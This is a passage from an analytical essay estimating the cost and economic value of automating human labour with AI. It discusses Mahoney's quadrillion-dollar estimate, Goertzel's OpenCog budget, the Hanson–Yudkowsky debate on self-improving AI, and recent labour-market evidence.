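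Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose total for world wages appeared earlier, asked what a machine worker would have to cost for growth to become explosive, which they define as world output at least 30% above its previous peak every year. In Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the economy invests a fraction s of its output in machine workers and other capital. They assume no technological progress at all. Using American figures, they find that growth passes 30% if a machine worker costs less than

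s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, assuming the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and using the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, investing 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, the cost would be $1.5 million and no possible savings rate would be enough, although cheaper chips would change that.

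At 30% growth a year, the extra output exceeds all of today's labour income in less than two years. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, Mahoney's quadrillion could be far too low. They consider nine counterarguments and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They take regulation and physical bottlenecks seriously, and they point out that their models have never been tested on an economy growing nearly that fast.

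Most economists seem to expect much less. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts considered a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They expected this to bring 1.5% of extra growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. He finds that estimate hard to reconcile with the scenario.

### Acemoglu's much lower figure

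The best-known low estimate, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the saving on that work. About a fifth of the work in the American economy was exposed to AI, and he expected automation to pay for itself within ten years in 23% of that fifth, or 4.6% of all work. He put the cost saving on those tasks at about 14%.

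If the same proportion held worldwide, the gain would be about $830 billion a year. Capitalising that with r − g at 4% gives a present value of roughly $21 trillion, about a fiftieth of a quadrillion.

Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI that does a few tasks somewhat more cheaply, so his result doesn't contradict Mahoney's. If AI did all work and labour were free, the same multiplication would give labour's whole share of output, which is L again. The two men differ over what the machines can do. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early systems, and the 4.6% looks low for the AI of late 2026. His method is still a useful check on anyone who goes straight from an impressive demonstration to the world's wage bill. If half the cost of a house is desk work and that work becomes free, the house still costs half as much as before, because the rest, such as bricklaying, still has to be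 paid for.

### Revenue and jobs by late 2026

AI companies' revenues are large, but tiny compared with L. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Revenue has probably grown a good deal since, but even ten times that amount would be 0.3% of the world's labour income.

Revenue can understate the value that users get, as it does with the bookkeeping program, but there is little sign of that extra value in world growth, which the IMF forecast to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) attributes much of the economy's resilience to investment in AI infrastructure. Building data centres adds to output even if the AI they run never replaces any workers.

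Labour's share of income has barely moved either, falling from 53.0% to 52.4% in the decade to 2024. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*, the steepest fall came in 2023, when post-pandemic inflation peaked, and wages have since been catching up with prices. Large-scale automation should cause a lasting fall in the share.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according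 to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so an effect would probably appear first among beginners. But interest rates were also rising quickly in late 2022, which may account for some of the drop.

Forecasts of how many jobs AI will eventually affect are much higher. In The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, says AI will affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, counting jobs it improves as well as those it eliminates. The International Labour Organization's narrower estimate, from 2025, is that 7.5% of workers were in occupations where generative AI could automate most tasks. At average pay, those workers would earn about $5 trillion a year.

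Mahoney's remark in December 2025 that AI had not dented the job market was therefore right about the totals, and nearly right a year later, with young workers as the main exception. But total employment is a crude measure of automation. The International Labour Organization expected world employment to grow by 1.5% in 2025, or 53 million jobs. AI could have taken over 1% of the world's work that year, worth some $660 billion at present wages, and the number of people with jobs might still have risen.

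## The quadrillion-dollar estimate of the cost

Around 2000, in *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney tried to estimate the cost of a machine that handles language as well as a person. He defined the cost as the number of bits in the language model, which he expected to be the main influence on the dollar price. He compared the sizes of more than 30 published models with how well they predicted text, and looked for the size at which the trend would reach human performance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in 1950 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on how well people guess the next letter in a book. Mahoney's trend reached that range between 10^8 and 10^10 characters of training text. Alan Turing had guessed 10^9 bits, without explaining why.

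Mahoney estimates that a person takes in about a billion characters of text over a lifetime. His 2013 cost estimate of $1 quadrillion is for the whole of humanity.

### Nine years of dictation

In his 2025 essay, Mahoney gives the total cost and its main component, which is collecting a gigabit (10^9 bits) of knowledge from each person as fast as people can speak or type. The rest of the calculation below is a reconstruction from numbers he mostly used elsewhere, and his own calculation may have been different.

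The gigabit matches an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, which Mahoney cited in 2008, of how much a person's long-term memory holds. For the speed, Mahoney used 150 words a minute in 2019. That is about 900 characters, counting spaces. Mahoney rounds Shannon's estimate to one bit per character, so a speaker delivers about 900 bits a minute:

10^9 bits ÷ 900 bits per minute ≈ 1.1 million minutes ≈ 18,500 hours.

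This is about nine years of full-time talking. His 2008 figure for labour is $10,000 a year, or $5 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, collecting one person's knowledge costs about $93,000, and collecting ten billion people's costs $930 trillion.

The cost is therefore about nine years' pay for everyone on Earth. The value of automating labour came to about 25 years of the world's labour income, at a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%. Both figures are multiples of wages and would double if wages did, so it is not very surprising that they are similar in size.

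Most of the inputs can change the estimate by a factor of two to four. If English carries only 0.6 bits per character, people have to say more to convey a gigabit, and the total rises to $1.5 quadrillion. At 1.3 bits, the total falls to $710 trillion. If people type at 40 words a minute instead of speaking, the total rises to $3.5 quadrillion. If only the world's 3.5 billion or so workers have to be interviewed, the total falls to about $320 trillion.

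### What people know in common

The assumption that matters most is that no two people know the same thing. As reconstructed, the sum pays ten billion people to explain, one after another, that water is wet. If u is the fraction of a person's knowledge that nobody else has supplied and no record contains, then

cost = u × $930 trillion.

At u = 10% the cost is $93 trillion, at 1% it is $9.3 trillion, and at 0.1% it is under $1 trillion. If Mahoney allowed for overlap in 2013, he must have used higher figures for something else, such as wages.

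Staff turnover gives a rough idea of u. When a bus driver retires, her replacement learns the routes in a few weeks, without nine years of interviews, because the replacement already knows about traffic, money and drunk passengers. If the average job takes 200 hours to explain, explaining 3.5 billion jobs at $5 an hour would cost $3.5 trillion, less than half a percent of the original estimate.

Two hundred hours is too little for some jobs. An engineer who has looked after the same chemical plant for 30 years may know things that her successors will take a decade to rediscover, sometimes by damaging equipment. But much of what a person remembers, such as the faces of old classmates and the plots of films, has nothing to do with work.

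Mahoney could reply that machines also have to learn about the people they work for, as a good tutor learns what confuses each pupil. But recording this information doesn't cost $5 an hour, because people already share much of it. Customers tell human workers what they want without charging for it, and much of what people know about their jobs comes out in emails and meetings that somebody has already paid for. Mahoney's own network would have collected messages that people had reasons to write anyway. Recording all this does raise serious privacy problems.

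### A brain's worth of chips

In May 2024 Mahoney estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10 petaflops (10^16 operations per second) and a petabyte of memory (10^15 bytes). He started from 600 trillion connections between neurons, each carrying about 10 signals a second. That makes 6 × 10^15 signals a second, and if each takes a multiplication and an addition, the total is about 10^16 operations a second. A petabyte allows one or two bytes for each connection. He wrote that automating human labour would take several billion times this much computing power and memory.

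Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and has sold for around $30,000. Giving five billion artificial workers ten chips each would cost $300,000 per worker, or $1.5 quadrillion in total, not counting buildings, cooling or robots. It would take 50 billion chips, 500 times as many as Cunningham expects to exist in 2030. An order near that size would push up the price until manufacturers built more factories.

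The chips would also use 35 terawatts of electricity, roughly ten times what the world generates. Mahoney worried about energy in 2019, when he estimated that the brain uses 10^-15 joules per operation and is a million times as efficient as transistors. An H100 now uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, only about 700 times his estimate for the brain.

On these numbers the hardware costs more than the knowledge. Mahoney nevertheless considered knowledge the main expense, probably because he expected hardware prices to keep falling while people went on talking at the same speed. In 2008 he assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months to two years. He thought language might need only 10^13 operations per second, in which case machines could undercut a $10,000-a-year worker in 10 to 15 years at the earliest. He expected it to take 30 years if there turned out to be no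 shortcut to simulating the brain, which would need a thousand times as much computing power, or ten more halvings of the cost.

By 2019 Mahoney was much gloomier. He wrote that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, was dead unless people learned to compute by moving atoms instead of electrons, though he believed they eventually would.

Prices have still kept falling. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the price around 2015 at about $3 for a billion operations per second, so 10 petaflops would have cost $30 million. The H100 is a hundred times cheaper per operation, partly because it does less precise arithmetic. AI Impacts estimated that the price had fallen tenfold about every four years over the quarter-century before its report. A 54-year series from Wikipedia shows nearly the same rate, but AI Impacts considers it dubious because the series' 2015 figure was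 less than a tenth of any current price AI Impacts could find. Another tenfold fall would reduce the $1.5 quadrillion to $150 trillion.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary far more than chip prices do. AI Impacts gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 operations per second, so hardware to match a single brain would have cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion at the prices of the time. Joe Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another scales up to the whole brain from a part whose function machines can already approximate. Carlsmith's best guess was 10^15 operations per second, a tenth of Mahoney's figure, and his high-end estimate was 10^22.

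Memory is an even bigger problem for a design with a separate brain for every worker. AI Impacts estimates that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 to store on disk in 2015. At the same price, Mahoney's petabyte would cost $30,000, but disks are much too slow for a system that uses every connection ten times a second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding a petabyte would take 12,500 of them, at a cost of $375 million per worker.

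Language models avoid most of this expense because many users can share one set of parameters. A chip reads a parameter from memory once and applies it to dozens of conversations, so each extra AI worker needs only a little memory of its own. The brain may also hold much less information than its 100 trillion synapses suggest. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that what a brain has learned amounts to at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a gaming graphics card.

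We can also base the estimate on the computing a working model uses instead of on the brain. A model with 100 billion parameters, writing 50 fragments of text a second, performs about 10^13 operations per second, which happens to equal Mahoney's low figure from 2008. An H100 at full speed could run a hundred such streams, so the chips for each stream would cost $300, and those for five billion streams would cost $1.5 trillion. But chips rarely run at full speed, and hard tasks need bigger models and longer reasoning. Allowing for thirty times as much computing brings the total to $45 trillion. Even then, a model of this kind might not be able to do every job, and physical work would also require robots.

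### Adding up the parts

The last part of the estimate is the cost of software. Mahoney pointed out in 2019 that human DNA contains about 6 × 10^9 bits, which he equated to 300 million lines of code, and that programmers had each written about ten lines a day since 1950. If an AGI needed that much code, 120,000 programmers would take a year to write it. At $100,000 each, they would cost $12 billion.

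He didn't think automating the programming would save much, since evolution had needed some 10^50 copying operations to produce our DNA. But programmers don't work by blind trial and error, as evolution does. The code that trains a language model is also far shorter than 300 million lines, because the model's abilities are in its parameters.

| Part | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10 billion people, no overlap | $930 trillion |
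| Knowledge | 1% of each person's knowledge is new | $9 trillion |
| Hardware | 10 petaflops for each of 5 billion workers | $1,500 trillion |
| Hardware | The same, after a tenfold fall in prices | $150 trillion |
| Hardware | Shared 100-billion-parameter models, with a thirtyfold allowance | $45 trillion |
| Software | 300 million lines at ten a day | $0.012 trillion |

The total is $2.4 quadrillion with the highest figure for each part. With the lowest, it is about $54 trillion, less than the world pays for labour in a year. Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar estimate is within this range, but reaching it requires assuming either that people's knowledge hardly overlaps or that every artificial worker needs its own brain-sized computer at roughly today's prices.

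### What better predictions cost

Mahoney had another reason to expect a high price, which was that each improvement in his compression tests cost more than the one before. Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, uses the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Three entries from the March 2026 ranking show the pattern:

| Program | Time per byte (nanoseconds) | Final size (megabytes) |
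|---|---|---|
| bsc | 23 | 164.0 |
| lpaq9m | 868 | 144.1 |
| cmix | 622,949 | 108.2 |

The second program takes 38 times as long as the first and saves 19.9 megabytes. The third takes 718 times as long as the second and saves another 35.8. In both cases that works out at about 12.5 megabytes for each tenfold increase in time, or

size ≈ 164 − 12.5 × log10(time ÷ 23).

So if one improvement costs a dollar of computer time, the next of the same size costs $10 and the one after that $100.

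Some programs fit the formula less closely. For example, durilca takes 1,398 nanoseconds per byte and compresses the file to 127.8 megabytes, when the formula predicts about 142. However, durilca uses 13 gigabytes of memory, over eight times as much as lpaq9m. The current leader, nncp, compresses the file slightly more than cmix does, in less than half the time. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Volunteers timed many of the programs on different machines, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

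Mahoney's trend covers up to 32 gigabytes of memory and one to a million operations per byte. His target for human-level language is 10^13 bits of memory (about 1,250 gigabytes) and 10^14 operations per character, assuming a tenth of the brain handles language. The computing target is 100 million times the most he tested.

The formula can't hold for eight more steps, which would take another 100 megabytes off cmix's result and leave 8, or about 0.07 bits per character. Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits corresponds to 75 megabytes, though his range is only a rough guide here because the Wikipedia file is full of formatting code. At 12.5 megabytes a step, programs would reach 75 megabytes in less than three steps. Either the gains will shrink well before Mahoney's target, or programs will predict this text as well as people do with far less computing than he allowed.

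The benchmark is also a poor measure of what programs gain by learning from more text. The final size includes the decompression program, so a program can't contain a large store of knowledge and has to learn most of its English from the gigabyte it is compressing. This makes the benchmark a good test of how much a program can learn from one lifetime's reading, but developers of language models trained their programs on thousands of times as much text.

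A small gain in compression can also be worth a lot. In a book of worked sums, the answers take up only a few characters on each line, so a program that learns to add will compress the file only slightly better than one that doesn't. An employer would still much rather have the program that can add.

### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel had objected to the knowledge argument long before chat assistants existed. When Mahoney repeated in February 2019 that people can pass on knowledge at only about 150 words a minute, Goertzel replied that this "obviously makes no sense". Face-recognition programs had learned much faster than that by taking in huge numbers of photographs at once. He argued that once machines could process language well enough, they would read the web, and nobody would have to type the knowledge in.

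He was right, except about the order of events. Machines learned language by reading, as Mahoney's work on prediction would suggest, rather than learning it before they started to read.

A training run on ten trillion fragments uses about 4 × 10^13 characters, or roughly 4 × 10^13 bits by Shannon's estimate. This is thousands of times Mahoney's upper estimate of 10^10 characters, made around 2000, but only four millionths of the 10^19 bits that ten billion people would dictate. At $5 an hour, people could dictate the whole training set for $3.7 billion. Developers did not have to pay that, because people had already written the text for their own reasons. Some of the text did lead to a payment, though. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

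So the knowledge a model needs to be useful in many fields is a tiny fraction of what people know. Acquiring it is also a one-time expense. In the formula F + N × c, it belongs in F, the cost of the first system, because every copy can use it. Mahoney instead calculates his total as though nearly every piece of knowledge belonged to a single worker.

The two men also disagreed about self-improvement. Mahoney argued that a machine able to improve itself without limit would have to match all of human civilisation, not one person, which raised the requirement by a factor of seven billion. If so, the first such system would cost about as much as enough systems for the whole economy. Goertzel called this an upper bound and thought that a system designed for the purpose could do it with much less. He accepted that large amounts of hardware and many sensors would help, but thought Mahoney overstated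 their importance and underestimated what better algorithms could do.

### What nobody has written down

Mahoney's argument is stronger for knowledge that isn't on the web. Some of it is private, such as a bank's lending records. These already exist, so the difficulty is getting permission to use them, and a model can read them when it starts work, as a new employee would. Other knowledge is local, such as which of a factory's machines jams in damp weather. Somebody has to tell the model this, or let it watch for long enough to notice. The cost of teaching local knowledge does rise with the number of workplaces, and it recurs whenever a factory buys new machines.

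Other knowledge is unwritten because experts have reasons not to publish it. In April 2008 a correspondent on an AGI mailing list told Mahoney about neuroscientists who noticed that they had to examine about 200 synapses to find one that had any effect. They had no practical way to prove the number, so they wouldn't publish it, but they were happy to mention it in conversation. Asking them for it would take a minute and wouldn't require the rest of a scientist's gigabit, though Mahoney could take the example as proof that a machine has to talk to people.

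Mahoney argued that a program sealed off from the world cannot improve itself into an AGI. Information theory gives this some support. If a program receives no input and makes no random choices, its state depends only on its starting code and the number of steps it has run. After t steps, it has therefore gained at most about log2(t) bits of information, or about 40 bits after a trillion steps.

But a program can become far more capable without gaining information in this sense. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human by playing against itself. The rules already determine which moves are best, but AlphaZero needed computation to find good ones. Computation alone can't reveal which customers pay late, because that doesn't follow from any rules.

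AI developers now buy both expert knowledge and places to practise. A practice environment might be a copy of an accounting program with a set of tasks and an automatic check on the results. People build it once, and the model can then attempt the tasks millions of times without anyone explaining anything. In September 2025 TechCrunch cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters.

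Mercor, a competitor that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That hourly rate is 17 times the wage in the reconstructed sum, so Mahoney was right that some human knowledge is worth buying at a high price even after a machine has been trained on the web. The daily spending buys about 17,600 hours, nearly enough for one person to dictate a gigabit. At that rate, Mercor would need about 29 million years to collect a gigabit from each of ten billion people. Its customers instead pay for a few thousand hours on a subject where their models do badly, and every copy of the model can then use what it learned.

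## OpenCog and the case for a small team

Goertzel put the cost of the first step towards AGI at $25 million, about a forty-millionth of Mahoney's quadrillion. When he published the budget in October 2010, he and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book about a design called CogPrime, which they were building in open-source software called OpenCog. He admitted that he could be wrong, but he believed that he knew how to build a machine that could think at a human level, that the computers of the day could run it, and that he lacked only the money.

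### Thirty-three people for five years

Most of the budget was for salaries. Ten people would write the AI, five would make it run efficiently on a network of computers, five would work on robots and five on a virtual world. The other eight included Goertzel himself, two software testers and a "Minister of Information" to keep the documentation in order. He allowed $130,000 a year for each:

33 × $130,000 ≈ $4.3 million a year.

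He rounded this up to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The extra $700,000 or so a year, 14% of the total, was for hardware and a nice office. He thought the same project would cost $35 million in Silicon Valley, and perhaps $10 million in Brazil or China.

The $25 million was supposed to produce an "AGI toddler", a program that controlled a robot or a virtual body and could respond sensibly to an instruction like "Build me something surprising out of blocks." Goertzel guessed this would take five years, though he allowed for anything from three to eight. Even if he was right, a toddler would not be economically valuable, so the money would cover only part of the cost of the first system that was. He thought the step from a toddler to a prize-winning scientist might not take much longer. He also hoped that a good enough demonstration would attract money to AGI, as Sputnik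 had to space flight.

OpenCog had four main components in its early years:

- **DeSTIN** was a neural network for vision that could recognise handwritten digits.
- **RelEx** used hand-written rules to work out the structure of English sentences.
- **MOSES** evolved small programs to fit a set of data. It kept the candidates that fitted best, varied them and tried again.
- **AtomSpace** was the shared memory. A link in it could join any number of items, including other links, so it could hold both "the red block is on the blue one" and "Anna thinks the red block is on the blue one".

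Roughly, RelEx would interpret the instruction about the blocks, DeSTIN would find them, and MOSES would look for a series of moves that built something. Each would put its results in AtomSpace for the others to use. The word "surprising" is the hard part, because the system would need some idea of what the person expected.

Goertzel estimated that his teams had coded about 40% of the design. He didn't expect that portion to provide 40% of the full system's abilities, just as he wouldn't expect it of 40% of a brain. His consulting company had also chosen which parts to code mainly according to its customers' needs. The budget was meant to pay for concentrated work on the rest, including several problems he considered as hard as a doctoral thesis.

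Goertzel had already led a team of this size. His company Webmind had 45 people working on AGI research between 1998 and 2001, when it closed. That amounts to at most about 135 person-years of work, and the new plan called for 165. Goertzel regarded Webmind's work as prototyping that had taught him what not to do, but an investor could just as reasonably have seen it as a failed first attempt.

### What happened to the plan

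Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford the $25 million, but nobody paid it. He had almost lined up a smaller sum, which then went to a two-year project in Hong Kong with a handful of staff. OpenCog's 2011 timetable still put "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021. Joel Pitt, one of the developers in Hong Kong, gave the ten-year target about a 12% chance.

In 2019, Mahoney asked Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, about the project's future. Vepstas answered with a blog post that compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone with a pair of binoculars can be an amateur but important discoveries take expensive equipment such as the Hubble Space Telescope.

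Mahoney then posted his diagnosis to the AGI mailing list. He wrote that DeSTIN and MOSES had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. RelEx was brittle, had trouble with ambiguous sentences and lacked an effective way to learn from ordinary text. AtomSpace worked poorly when spread over several machines, and nobody had ever used it to connect the other parts. Investors and developers had lost interest. Meanwhile, Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon had released speech recognition, face recognition and translation that worked. Vepstas thanked him for the post and said they were on the same wavelength.

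Astronomers can use Hubble without owning it. They apply for observing time, and a small group with a good question can get some. A small AI team can likewise rent chips by the hour, so it has to pay for the hours it needs but doesn't have to buy a data centre.

Goertzel agreed that OpenCog had attracted less money and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he thought its architecture and ideas were still sound. He pointed out that the inventors of neural networks had also been disappointed in the 1960s and early 1970s. The money and hardware eventually came, and success looked inevitable in hindsight.

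### What an underfunded failure can prove

Suppose that in 2010 you gave Goertzel's design a 10% chance of being right. Suppose also that a right design would succeed 70% of the time with the full $25 million, but only 5% of the time with what he actually got, and that a wrong design would always fail. If he had got all the money and failed, the chance that the design was right would drop to

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%.

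After an underfunded failure, it is

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%,

which is hardly a change at all. So Goertzel was entitled to say that OpenCog's failure didn't refute the design. It didn't give anyone a reason to believe in the design either.

We can learn more from Mahoney's reasons than from the outcome. Five good programmers might well have fixed AtomSpace's trouble with multiple machines, and the budget included five for that kind of work. For RelEx, hiring more people would have produced more rules, but people have been adding rules to language programs for decades without running out of exceptions. Language models overcame this by learning from enormous amounts of text, which takes a lot of computing.

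Hardware was probably the weakest part of the budget. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on the system's successor, describes OpenCog as a product of a time when researchers lacked the hardware and data for rapid experiments, so progress came mainly from thinking about the nature of intelligence. Yet in 2010 Goertzel had said existing computers were enough. Both statements could be true if those computers were powerful enough to run a finished toddler-level system, but not to let researchers test the thousands of versions it might take to find one that worked. A developer has to pay for the failed versions too, and $700,000 a year would not have covered many of them.

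The comparison with neural networks has the same problem. People gave up on neural networks too early, but the networks later succeeded because of vastly more computing and data. Their history therefore supports patience with an unfashionable design much better than it supports a budget that is 86% salaries. Many other ideas from the 1960s were short of money and have never worked.

Goertzel has not changed his mind. In the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (May 2026), he said serious researchers understood that making language models bigger would not lead to full human-level AGI. In a debate with Liron Shapira, he predicted AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it.

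Others think the well-funded approach has already produced AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI was here, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 puts a program into unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to discover the goal, which is closer to a toddler's situation than most tests are. Goertzel could still be right that his design would have worked, but its main selling point was a low-cost route to abilities nobody else had, and companies now sell many of those abilities.

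### A billion dollars in small pieces

The case for small teams doesn't depend on OpenCog. If AGI mainly requires a new idea, the cost is that of finding the idea and doing some engineering, which a few clever people might manage. Sceptics of OpenCog's timetable thought AGI was more like colonising Mars, an enormous engineering job that no single insight could make small. But engineers can at least list what a Mars colony needs, such as rockets, fuel and life support, whereas in 2010 nobody could write such a list for AGI, so nobody could show that it had to be long.

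Vepstas seems to have been drawn to both views. A few days after agreeing with Mahoney, he wrote that he was quite certain one could do better than neural networks, and more easily, and was perplexed that nobody tried the obvious things. Peter Voss, another AGI developer, was more optimistic. In a message that Robert Benjamin quoted, Voss said that his own project had made steady progress over 17 years on about $10 million and 150 person-years of work, and that an early version had led to a company with about 100 employees. He thought $100 million could go a long way towards a working "proto AGI", and that DeepMind had made poor use of two or three times as much because it lacked a proper theory of intelligence. DeepMind's later record makes his judgment of it look wrong. Voss's company is decent evidence that a small team can build something people will pay for, but that is much easier than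 building AGI.

If you don't know which small team is right, you can fund a lot of them. In September 2008 Steve Richfield suggested on the AGI list that spending about a billion dollars across all the different approaches would show where the easy gains were and guide how later billions were spent. He doubted that success would take a trillion.

A billion dollars would have paid for 40 projects of OpenCog's planned size. If each had an independent 2% chance of finding the missing idea, the chance that at least one would succeed is

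1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

That is an excellent bet for a prize worth tens of trillions a year, but it assumes the 40 attempts are independent. If they all needed a thousand times more computing than anyone could afford, they would all fail, and we would learn no more from 40 failures than from one.

Mahoney replied that researchers had already made all the easy advances by the early 1960s. He listed neural networks, machine translation, theorem proving, game playing, speech recognition and more, with 18 references, and said that most improvements since had been incremental. He added that Google and Microsoft had strong incentives to develop AI and billions to spend, and concluded, "Maybe the problem really is hard."

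He was right that the problem was hard, but the list is a strange way to show it. One of the neural networks on it was an electromechanical device with four neurons. Building such an early device doesn't mean that people had exhausted the possibilities of neural networks by 1960.

In 2012, four years after this exchange, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards and won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. This is one of the best examples for Richfield's side, since the equipment cost less than a used car and the result changed the direction of the field. However, they trained the network on more than a million photographs that other people had collected and labelled, and Google hired all three the next year. A small team can develop the decisive idea cheaply and still not build the valuable system, because richer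 organisations can read the paper or hire its team.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

A small team might keep its lead if its system could improve itself. The system would then supply the labour that the team couldn't afford, and each improvement would make the next one easier. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

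Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It would keep the best improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

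The answer depends heavily on how long each round takes. A project whose work is worth $5 million a year has to double about 25 times to match a world economy of $126 trillion. If it doubles every year, that takes about 26 years, allowing for 3% annual growth in the rest of the world, so competitors would have plenty of time to copy it. If it doubles every month, it takes about two years. If it grows 10% a year, which most companies would be happy with, it takes around 260 years.

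Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in one demonstration. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up, although it should have pulled far ahead of everyone else if a head start on self-improving tools were enough. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had seen today's tools in advance, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

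Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better text editor saves a programmer some time but doesn't make the programmer any cleverer. An AI that improves its own thinking would immediately use the improvement to look for the next one. He called the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input "recursivity". He focused mostly on this and on the advantages that winners accumulate, and thought both helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

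Hanson replied that he didn't see AIs accumulating more of an advantage than human teams with good tools do. He had listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest, and two of them matter especially for a small team. One is "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The other is secrecy, since rivals copy whatever leaks. Hanson thought information had become much leakier over history, and that this was why farming and industry had spread to many winners.

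AI since 2008 looks more like Hanson's picture on both counts. A few big ideas mattered a great deal, but turning them into useful systems took a huge number of small improvements by thousands of people, and several leading companies have stayed close to one another. But Yudkowsky's argument was about systems that do the research themselves, and for most of that period none existed.

### A civilisation or a laboratory

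Mahoney thought self-improvement required the intelligence of a whole civilisation, which resembles Hanson's argument taken to its limit. One clever person alone can't make a computer chip. Chips depend on miners, chemists, lens makers and the people who feed them, so in a sense it takes everybody to improve a computer. Mahoney thought civilisation was already improving itself this way, causing both the economy and the population to grow faster than exponentially. The claim about population was out of date by 2019, as its growth had been slowing since about 1970.

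But a system that improves itself doesn't have to replace everyone it depends on. An AI laboratory buys its chips and electricity and reads other people's papers, and an AI doing the laboratory's research could do the same. It would have to replace only a few thousand researchers and engineers, about a millionth of Mahoney's seven billion people, so Goertzel was right to call the figure an upper bound. Mahoney's argument still applies to improvement without limit, because the system would eventually need more chips than existing factories can make. After that, its progress would depend on how fast people or robots could build new factories.

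I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms rises by 1%, and let e be the resulting percentage change in how much further improvement researchers and their machines make each year. Then

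e = s + (c × a).

Here s is the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make new ones easier or harder to find. The 1% gain in efficiency makes AI a% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds c% to the yearly improvement. If e is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips, while below 1 growth gradually slows. With s = 0.5, a = 0.4 and c = 1, for example, e is 0.9, so growth still slows even though AI helps a good deal with its own development.

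They roughly estimate that progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. They also warn that a shortage of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could weaken this feedback loop.

### AI that does AI research

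The best recent evidence on judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

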